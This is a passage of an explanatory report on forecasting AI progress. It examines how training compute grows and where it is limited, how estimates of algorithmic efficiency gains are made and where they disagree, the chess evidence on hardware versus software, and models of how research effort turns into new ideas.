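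AI companies spend most of their research compute budget on experiments and other preparatory work. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock exchange. Final training runs for released models accounted for 9.6 per cent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models.

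The estimates have wide margins of error. One MiniMax video model might have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, and excluding its model family lowers the company's share to about 12 per cent. The percentages measure spending, not FLOP, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because jobs fail and machines sit idle between tests.

A company that copies the leaders can skip many failed experiments. This may explain MiniMax's higher share, although Z.ai does not fit the pattern. As with distillation, copying does not let the first company to reach AGI avoid the expensive search.

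#### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute

The final training run can be a misleading measure of hardware growth, as OpenAI's GPT-5 shows. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 needed less training compute than its predecessor because OpenAI had found a better use for that compute. Earlier GPT models had each been about 100 times larger than the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing that pattern would have taken about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training.

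Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stages that refine a model. New methods of teaching models to reason then made post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In its example, pre-training spending falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million, which reduces the total from $202 million to $22 million.

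Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, training data and time, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model. Its total compute spending on research and development still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. If it started at one hundredth of pre-training compute, it would match it in eight months, and further growth would then require a much larger total budget. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 is now out, but the prediction is hard to check without figures for recent closed models.

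### Physical and economic limits

#### Length of the run

Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and they will probably stop getting longer first. A developer who starts a run early locks in older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length D that must end on a fixed date achieves useful work proportional to

D × e^(−gD),

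which is greatest when D = 1/g. Epoch AI uses growth of 3 times a year for algorithms and 1.35 times for hardware performance per dollar. Then g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Faster algorithmic progress would make it shorter still.

On current trends, frontier runs will reach this length around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If everything else continued as before, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5. Developers could make up the difference only by adding chips faster.

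#### Power

Pilz and colleagues consider power the most likely constraint on individual supercomputers. The 9 GW they project for a single machine in 2030 is the output of nine nuclear reactors, more than any industrial facility needs today. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW in late 2025, so that machine would need nearly a third as much. Developers can avoid needing so much power in one place by spreading a run over several sites, as Google DeepMind reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. The run still needs the electricity, but it can come from smaller supplies.

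#### Chips and memory

Total chip production looks less restrictive. Pilz and colleagues estimate that factories will make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030, so a two-million-chip machine would use between 1 and 27 per cent of that year's output. At the low end of production, four such machines would need more than the whole year's supply. The range is wide because current production and its growth are both uncertain.

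Processors also need fast memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Nvidia's H800, for example, has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections, so Denain and Wu assume that developers achieve a smaller share of its peak speed. A memory shortage could hold back training even if factories made plenty of processors.

#### Transistors

Smaller transistors once made chips much faster without increasing their power use. Chip makers now get part of each improvement by building chips that use more power. Total system power per AI chip rose from about 470 watts in Summit, the leading AI supercomputer of 2019, to about 1,500 watts in Colossus, the leader in March 2025.

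Another part of the gain has come from less precise arithmetic. Training has moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit, and chips can do more operations per second with shorter numbers. There are few bits left to remove. However, chips are still improving quickly in other ways. The 49 per cent growth in performance per dollar excludes the gain from shorter numbers, because Epoch AI weights each operation by its number of bits.

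### Whether growth slows before 2030

The best argument for a slowdown is financial. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI could outpace the industry because it started with a small share. Even at the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute.

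That room for growth will run out. If the two companies start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples, they will have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the industry's. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, even with better chips.

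AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. If it doubled annually, it would exceed present world output in seven years. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Without that speed-up, Epoch AI still does not expect progress to stop, because the stock of chips would keep growing for years even if investment stayed constant.

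Epoch AI calls its estimates of each company's compute tentative. The argument also concerns all the compute a company controls, and training compute could grow faster than that total for a while. If final training runs use 10 per cent of a company's research compute, raising their share to 40 per cent would quadruple training compute without new chips, but leave less for experiments.

Pilz and colleagues make the best case that growth can last until 2030. They find that there would be enough chips, and they argue that companies already investing on this scale could afford a $200 billion machine, plus perhaps $90 billion for its buildings. In 2025, Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure and Amazon's cloud business more than $100 billion. OpenAI announced up to $500 billion over four years for its Stargate project. Distributed training would ease the power problem. Growth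 until 2030 still depends on AI products earning enough to justify the investment.

Events since then mostly support them. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Sites already under construction would keep up with the projected trend until 2028, when the leading machine should need 2 GW. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is due to reach about 2.3 GW that year. However, a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so today's construction is weak evidence about 2030.

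Growth near the current rate looks likely until about 2028 and much less certain afterwards. Suppose a leading company's compute grows fourfold a year from the end of 2025, then slows to 2.5 times a year in mid-2028. By the end of 2030 it would have about a third of the compute it would have had without the slowdown, and by the end of 2035 about a thirty-fourth. A sharp slowdown in 2028 would therefore change forecasts for 2030 much less than forecasts for 2035.

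## Algorithms: how fast they improve and how far they depend on hardware

If growth in compute slows after 2028, better algorithms could make up for the slowdown. How much they would help depends on how fast algorithms improve and whether they would keep improving without a steady supply of new chips. Estimates of the rate of improvement differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because researchers have used the same name for different measurements. Recent experiments also suggest that much of the past improvement came from methods that help only in large training runs.

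### Counting the compute behind a fixed result

Researchers usually report progress in machine learning as a higher score on some test, and often leave out the resources used to achieve it. To measure algorithmic progress, they instead fix a level of performance and track how much training compute reaching it takes.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used AlexNet as the fixed level. AlexNet is the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it had the right label among its five best guesses 79.1 per cent of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained a series of later networks, mostly from public code, and noted when each one first did as well. The compute used up to that moment is:

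FLOP per image × images in one pass through the data × number of passes

| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in FLOP per pass | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| GoogLeNet | 11x | 0.38x | 4.3x |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2x | 1.35x | 11x |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8x | 5.5x | 21x |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5x | 5.5x | 25x |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22x | 2.0x | 44x |

GoogLeNet needed more than two and a half times as much compute as AlexNet for each pass, but only an eleventh as many passes. By 2019, EfficientNet had cut the total compute to a 44th of AlexNet's, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law in its original form would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

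The 44-fold gain is approximate. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and counting only those would lower the gain to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also made the later networks' adjustments shrink more smoothly during training, a minor change that often made a network look two to four times more efficient.

Efficiency improved faster in machine translation, where a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, a doubling every six months. For ResNet-50, a stronger image network than AlexNet, efficiency doubled every 17 months. This was close to AlexNet's 16 months, which suggested that the choice of performance level might not matter much.

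The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends on the accuracy threshold chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given ImageNet accuracy halves, counting only the network's single best guess. The halving time was 7.7 months for 60 per cent accuracy, 6.7 months for 80 per cent, and about 20 days for 88 per cent. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that growing compute soon brings early models within reach of an easy threshold, so algorithms seem to have contributed little. To reach a hard threshold, an early model might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, which makes algorithms seem to have contributed nearly everything.

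### A scaling law with a time term

A single threshold also wastes most of the data, because models that fall short of it or far exceed it tell the researcher little. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided this by fitting one formula to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. Researchers had tested all of them on the same few collections of text. The starting point was a scaling law, which relates a model's error to its size and its training data:

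L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error in predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of adjustable parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants. The error falls more and more slowly as N and D grow.

Ho and colleagues then let time do some of the work of size and data:

effective N = N × e^(gt), effective D = D × e^(ht)

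Here t is the number of years since a base year, and g and h are the rates of algorithmic progress. A model built in a later year gets the error that a larger model with more data would have had in the base year. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add. If the model size needed for a given error halved every 24 months, and the data needed halved every 13 months, then the compute needed would halve every

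1 ÷ (1/24 + 1/13) = 8.4 months.

The 24 and 13 are invented for the example, but 8.4 months is the study's central estimate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed for a fixed result fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. The ten that best predicted the results of models left out of the fit gave a similar median of 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

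#### The split between compute and algorithms

Between 2014 and 2023 this trend would add up to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while physical training compute grew about a millionfold. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute, or 10.3 orders of magnitude. Chips and money account for six of those orders of magnitude, or 58 per cent.

That calculation divides up effective compute. Ho and colleagues also divided up the fall in error itself, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint gain. A factor's Shapley value here is the average fall in error when that factor is added, taken over every possible order of adding the factors. On this measure, larger models and more data, which both take compute, accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the fall, and algorithms for 5 to 40 per cent.

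Compute's share rose over time. It was 59 per cent for the step from a 2012 network to a 2016 LSTM (long short-term memory network, the leading design for text before the transformer), and 93 per cent for the step from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. The most likely reason is that developers began to spend far more on compute, since Ho and colleagues found no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed after the transformer appeared.

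The estimate is uncertain because new methods and bigger models arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. The dataset contains no directly observed gain of 22,000-fold, or even of 10,000-fold. The estimate also covers only pre-training, and it cannot separate better methods from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the gain. If so, some of the progress that forecasters credit to algorithms is due to the people who collect and label the data.

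### Estimates from 2025

By 2025 the text collections were no longer much use for measuring what people cared about, and newer benchmarks tend to become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by joining benchmarks together. They took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and gave each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

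C = k × log F + b

The slope k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Three families of Meta's Llama models supplied the slope, because models within a family share a training method and differ mainly in size and compute. The average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

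e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) = 5.9.

The estimate depends almost entirely on k. If extra compute adds little capability, the formula attributes more of the improvement to algorithms. The slope from the Llama 2 family gives a fourfold yearly fall, and the slope from Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold one. Ho and Denain's team distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no good reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold.

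A much higher figure came from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025. For a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, it lists each model that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model had needed. A line fitted through those models gives the yearly reduction in compute needed for that score. The median reduction across scores is 16-fold, and an average weighted by the author's judgement is 57-fold, which the title rounds up.

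| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Years covered | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7x |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Error in predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.7x (1.8x to 6.3x) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most capable models | Capability across 38 benchmarks | to 2025 | 6x (1x to 50x) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most efficient models | Capability across 38 benchmarks | to 2025 | 9x (3x to 40x) |
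| MIRI | Score on an average of ten benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x |

Some recent estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a comparison from February 2026, lists a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about threefold that other researchers derived from the falling prices of open models.

The estimates differ partly because they define algorithms differently. The two from 2025 include post-training, so they also count the gains from teaching models to reason. Ho and Denain's team tested for a change of pace and found that frontier capability had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. However, April 2024 was some months before the first reasoning models came out, and the same test wrongly detected a change 38 per cent of the time in simulated data that had none.

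Part of the spread is noise. MIRI's rates for single scores run from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and some rest on only two or three models. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* suspected that the result came from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. Leaving both out lowered the average from 57-fold to 44-fold but did not change the median, and the commenter withdrew the objection.

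The same reader had other reasons to think the figures too high. Developers tune later models to well-known benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. But the reader still thought threefold was too low for catch-up, and forecast that the compute needed for one fairly high score would fall about 13-fold over the following year. MIRI's author expected roughly 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold, so the two disagreed less than they seemed to.

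### Repeating an old result and reaching a new one

MIRI's figure describes how few resources a developer needs to repeat what someone else has already done. Effective compute in forecasts refers to the extra capability that better methods give the leading developer, and the two can differ widely.

Repeating a result is easier than achieving it first, partly because the follower can use distillation or copy the leader's methods. The follower also knows from the start that the result is possible, and the leader's first success is often wasteful. Suppose the first AGI takes 10^29 FLOP. With catch-up progress of 20-fold a year, a rival could match it a year later with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, but that progress would not have made the first AGI arrive any sooner.

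Measurements of repeated results may also miss progress at the frontier, because they start when someone first achieves a result, and the largest savings may come before that. A larger version of DeepMind's early program for Atari games could perhaps have learned to play Go as well as AlphaGo, the company's later Go program. Hernandez and Brown suggest that this could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. Nobody tried it, so no dataset includes the saving. Hernandez and Brown concluded that their 44-fold figure probably understates progress in image recognition, since it leaves out whatever AlexNet had saved over its predecessors.

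So catch-up rates don't set an upper or lower limit on progress at the frontier. The 2.7-fold and 6-fold estimates are more relevant for forecasting the first AGI, and the threefold growth in the earlier illustrative timetable falls between them. Using sixtyfold a year for that forecast would be a mistake, and would close a gap of six orders of magnitude in little more than three years even if compute did not grow.

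### Dividing the credit in older fields

Computer scientists had compared hardware with algorithms long before language models. Katja Grace's 2013 study, which Hernandez and Brown summarise, covered chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. She found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware, and that improvement was mostly gradual. For the board games, she estimated how much doubling computing power improves play and attributed the rest of the improvement to software. She advised treating the figures as optimistic, because people notice and measure the problems on which they are making fast progress.

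Software for mixed-integer programming (finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers) doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. That is a gain of several hundred thousandfold, compared with about 1,500-fold from Moore's law. The benchmark came from the head of a company that sells such software, so some caution is reasonable.

In tests of satisfiability solvers, which look for a way to make a set of logical conditions true together, newer algorithms and newer hardware helped by nearly the same amount. Solvers from 2019 running on 1999 computers solved about as many problems as old solvers running on 2019 computers.

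Many algorithms hardly improve, though. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traced the history of more than 100 families of algorithms. During the 1970s researchers improved 34 per cent of the families then known, and the rate fell in later decades. Some algorithms may already have been as good as theory allows, or researchers may have already found the easy improvements. For problems of moderate size, between 30 and 43 per cent of the families had improved faster than hardware.

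In modern AI, compute has usually contributed more than algorithms. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, for a combined gain of 7.5 million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounted for 80 per cent of that gain. The split was more even in image recognition, where Erdil and Besiroglu attributed 25 to 70 per cent of progress to algorithms.

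### Why the chess ranking reverses

Chess shows why such percentages should not be taken as fixed. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano compared Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, from 2016. With Stockfish 8, a team could have won in 1995 for about one-fiftieth of what the winner spent on computing. With Fritz and modern hardware, it could have won for far less than one-thousandth. By that standard, hardware had improved much more than software.

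Christiano then changed the standard to the 2015 level of play. This made software look far more important, because nobody can realistically scale the old program up to that level.

Measurements by a chess programmer explain the reversal. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, ran Stockfish 8 with less and less computing power and recorded its Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength. The world champion Garry Kasparov was rated about 2,860 in 1997.

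| Positions examined per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 |
| 68,300 | 2,802 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

Each row has one sixteenth of the computing power of the row above, and the successive cuts lower performance by 97, 403 and 899 points. The gain from extra computing power therefore shrinks from large to hardly anything as a program gets more of it.

Suppose an old program follows a curve of this shape but levels off near 3,000. To play at 2,500, it might need 50 times as much computing as a new program, a gap that cheaper chips will soon close. No amount of computing would let it play at 3,200, which the new program can reach. Chips became cheaper by the same factor in both cases, so whether algorithms or hardware improved more depends on the level at which the programs are compared.

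The reverse of Hippke's test, with an old program on a new machine, soon hits this problem. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that the old program Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games it played against Stockfish on a modern computer, so the match could not measure how far behind it was.

Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimated that Stockfish could have matched Kasparov's playing strength on a 1994 home computer. Later measurements moved the date to 1997, about nine years before programs of the time were that strong on ordinary machines. Better software was therefore equivalent to roughly a decade of chip progress at that level.

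Forecasters of AGI face a harder version of the 2015 standard. No present system meets the threshold, so nobody knows whether today's methods would reach it with 100 times more compute or level off below it. Forecasters who expect these methods to keep improving will think hardware matters most, while those who expect them to level off will think algorithms do. Past percentages cannot settle this because researchers calculated them at performance levels that some system had already reached.

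### Gains that appear only at large scale

All the yearly rates above assume that a better method saves the same share of compute in small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by looking for the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain.

They began with ablations, experiments in which a researcher removes one component from a model and measures how much more compute it then needs to reach the same error. The ablations covered the main changes to language models since 2017, such as better ways of marking word order, keeping signals inside the network at a stable size and adjusting the parameters. Most of these changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, they cut it 7.9-fold in a small model. The separate savings multiply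 to 21.7-fold, so their effects partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of cutting text into pieces and "mixture of experts" (a design that uses only part of the network at a time) raised the total to about 76-fold. That left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of it by varying the size of the run. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, with up to 29 million parameters, and compared the compute each design needed. For an easy error target the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and for a harder one 29 times less. They then extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

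| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352x |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7x |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,360x |

The second row is a correction to how developers divide a compute budget between model size and data. An influential rule from 2020 was to put most of any increase into larger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that data should grow just as fast, which makes little difference in small runs and more in large ones. These two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

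If this is right, a developer with a small budget gained much less from a decade of research. At 10^16 FLOP, the total improvement might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over ten years.

It also changes what a yearly rate means. If developers invented nothing after the mixture-of-experts transformer and simply built it larger every year, its advantage over an LSTM of equal compute would grow by 63 per cent a year, because the LSTM falls further behind in larger runs. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay at twofold, a growth rate of zero. A statistician who used LSTMs as the baseline would therefore report rapid algorithmic progress even though developers had invented nothing new. If compute grew half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the 63 per cent would fall to about 28 per cent, since √1.63 = 1.28.

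#### How far to trust the extrapolation

The evidence for the direction of this effect is good. The gap widens at two error targets, and other researchers had found the same difference between LSTMs and transformers in speech. The figure of 352 is much less certain because it comes from extrapolating two curves across several orders of magnitude, and a small change in the slope of the LSTM curve would change it considerably. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. The total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, which could be explained by data and many small inventions that Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Their inventory stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

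*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is less cautious and rejects the simple product of algorithms and compute outright. As an extreme alternative, it considers a model that again follows the weakest-link rule. In this model, better algorithms raise capability in proportion only while the developer has enough training compute to use them. Beyond that point, they add nothing until the developer gets more chips. The truth probably lies between the extremes, since the ablations found some savings that are the same at every size.

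Scale-dependence means that a compute shortage delays progress more than a simple calculation of effective compute implies. In the illustrative timetable with slow compute growth, the wait would probably be closer to 10.2 years than to 7.3. A shortage could also cause researchers to miss good ideas. A method that helps only in large runs looks mediocre or even harmful in a small test, and researchers who lack the compute for a large test may drop it.

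### Hardware growth as a cause of better algorithms

Brundage noted that more hardware lets researchers run more experiments. The economist Robin Hanson goes further and holds that hardware growth causes algorithmic gains. That would explain why Grace found the two to be similar in size.

A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that if the price of computing had never fallen, most of the clever methods of recent years would not exist, however talented the researchers. With little computing available, researchers would have been pushed into hand-made tweaks of no lasting value. They also could not have done the trial and error that, on this view, actually produces discoveries, even when the published papers describe the process differently. If so, running new software on an old computer does not show what people in the past could have achieved by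 thinking harder.

Carl Shulman similarly argued, in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, that forecasters should treat compute as the biggest source of change, because it had grown by many orders of magnitude and human effort in AI by only a few. He thought they should also count software gains that follow from better hardware as part of compute's effect. He added that new algorithms often work badly on old machines, which suggests that much software research consists of adapting to larger machines. Chess only partly supports him, since another participant pointed out that modern Stockfish also beats the old programs on equal hardware, except on machines too old to have enough memory to load Stockfish.

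Vanessa Kosoy, also an alignment researcher, doubted that this could pass some obvious tests. No amount of computing would make Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that answered with canned patterns, a match for GPT-3. Support vector machines, a popular method before neural networks took over, also could not equal the best image recognition with the same training data. If old methods cannot match new ones at any realistic price, hardware can hardly deserve most of the credit for the improvement.

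Mark Xu, another participant, suggested a way to reconcile them. On his view, every algorithm has a range of compute within which more compute helps, and beyond that range the returns drop steeply. Old and new methods perform about equally well on small machines, but a new method mainly extends the range, so performance keeps rising as chips get cheaper. This fits the chess curves and the widening gap between LSTMs and transformers that Gundlach and colleagues measured four years later. Kosoy found the idea interesting but asked why performance should keep rising smoothly through a series of quite different algorithms. Forecasts that assume a timely successor to the transformer need an answer to this question, and nobody in the exchange had a good one.

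Hanson and Kosoy can both be right, because each imagines removing a different driver. Researchers would not have found or used most of the new methods without cheaper chips, and most of the cheaper chips would have gone to waste without the new methods. Nearly all the progress would vanish if either driver were missing, so in that sense each is responsible for nearly all of it, and their shares add up to far more than 100 per cent. Shapley values make the shares add up to 100 by averaging. If two inputs are useless without each other, the method gives each exactly half. That is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it would badly mislead anyone who expected to keep half the progress after losing one input.

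## Human skill: how much researchers' numbers and ability matter

Better algorithms need people to think of them and chips to test them on, so more researchers, or better ones, should make AGI arrive sooner. How much sooner depends on two things that are hard to measure: how quickly good ideas become harder to find, and whether researchers can make up for a shortage of experimental compute.

### Numbers, ability and taste

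Human skill covers how many people work on AI, how able they are and how well they choose their experiments. AI researchers call the ability to choose well "research taste". It differs from technical competence, because a team can run every experiment flawlessly and still waste its compute on poor ideas. If a team has enough compute for 100 experiments a year and one in twenty produces a useful method, it finds five methods a year. A team with better taste, whose experiments succeed one time in ten, would find five with half the compute.

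Counting researchers doesn't account for their ability or taste. Muehlhauser and Sinick (2014) therefore proposed counting "quality-adjusted researcher years", in which a year of work by an excellent researcher counts for more than a year by a mediocre one. They argued that this measure, along with funding and computing power, is more relevant to AI progress than calendar years. Forecasting with this measure would require knowing how many quality-adjusted researcher years the progress so far has taken.

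The available measures did not establish the size of the AI research field. By most measures of authors, journals, conferences, prizes and grants, AI was about a tenth of computer science. But counts of people varied widely. One database listed 260,000 authors in AI, while the AI group of the main American computing society claimed "more than 1,000" members. By number of organisations, AI was 63 per cent as large as computer science, or 192 per cent if neighbouring fields such as computer vision were included.

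Nearly all these figures measure quantity. Muehlhauser and Sinick had little evidence of quality except prizes. Six of the 46 Turing Awards, computing's highest honour, had gone to work on AI. Citations are more plentiful but easy to inflate. One banking journal's impact factor, a measure of how often articles cite its recent work, fell from 2.7 to 0.7 when another journal's editor excluded the banking journal's self-citations.

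The number of researchers probably grows faster than their combined ability. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price estimated in 1961 that the number of scientists doubled about every 15 years, according to Sinick and Muehlhauser's notes. Measures of higher-quality science doubled only every 20 years, and those of lower-quality science every 10. At these rates, the number of scientists would rise 16-fold over 60 years, but higher-quality science only eightfold. AI may be an exception at the moment, because high pay can attract able people who would otherwise have gone into physics or finance.

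### How fast the workforce is growing

The leading AI companies' total staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. These totals include salespeople and lawyers, so the number of researchers may have grown more slowly. For example, if a company's staff grew 2.5-fold in a year while researchers fell from a half to a third of the total, the number of researchers would grow only 1.7-fold.

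The field as a whole grows much more slowly. Sinick and Muehlhauser found that the number of AI publications grew by about 50 per cent every five years between 1995 and 2010, or 8 per cent a year. Turchin's more recent estimate of tenfold growth a decade equals 26 per cent a year. A company can triple its research staff by hiring from universities and rivals without adding anyone to the field.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes a general problem with counting researchers. A narrow count of the people working on the leading projects often grows far faster than a broad count of everyone whose work might help, because it starts from a smaller number. For predicting the first AGI, the narrow count has the advantage of covering the people who have the chips to build it, but it ignores the work they would have published if they had not joined those projects.

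### The equation for new ideas

Economists often describe the search for ideas with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to study economic growth. Applied to AI, it is:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × R^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort, and c is a constant that converts effort into progress.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much it helps to have more people working at once. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. Turchin implicitly assumed a λ of 1, while Sandberg's doubts about large teams amount to a guess that λ is low. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of studies from many fields that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding effort, so Sandberg is probably closer to the truth.

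The exponent β (beta) shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

(dA/dt) ÷ A = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

The left side is now the growth rate of efficiency. If β is zero, a constant research effort produces the same percentage gain every year. If β is positive, the bottom of the fraction grows as efficiency improves, so each further gain of the same percentage takes more effort.

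Suppose that β and λ are both 1, and that 1,000 researchers double efficiency in their first year, from 1 to 2. If their number and ability stay the same, they add the same amount each year. Efficiency reaches 3 after two years and 4 after three, so its annual growth falls from 100 per cent in the first year to 50 per cent in the second, 33 per cent in the third and 10 per cent in the tenth. Doubling efficiency every year would require doubling research effort every year.

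In general, steady progress requires effort to grow β ÷ λ times as fast as efficiency on a logarithmic scale:

| β | λ | Yearly growth in effort needed to double efficiency each year | Researchers needed after ten years, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.4x | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 2x | 1 million |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4x | 1 billion |

The last row is impossible because it would require about an eighth of today's world population to be AI researchers. Growth in the workforce may have kept algorithmic progress steady so far, but it can't keep doing so indefinitely if β is much above zero.

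### Chips, the economy and software

The inverse ratio, λ ÷ β, measures the returns to research. A value of 2 means that when effort doubles, efficiency eventually doubles twice. The best-known evidence on these returns comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They found that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

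Ideas for better chips had clearly become harder to find, but the returns to research effort were still excellent. Doubling every two years is continuous growth of about 35 per cent a year, while an 18-fold rise in effort over roughly four decades is only about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of about 5. Progress can therefore be very fast even when β is positive, as long as effort keeps growing.

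The returns look much lower for the US economy as a whole. Between 1948 and 2014, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grew by 1.41 per cent a year, and research effort by 5.15 per cent. That gives returns of about 0.27, close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues estimated by a slightly different method.

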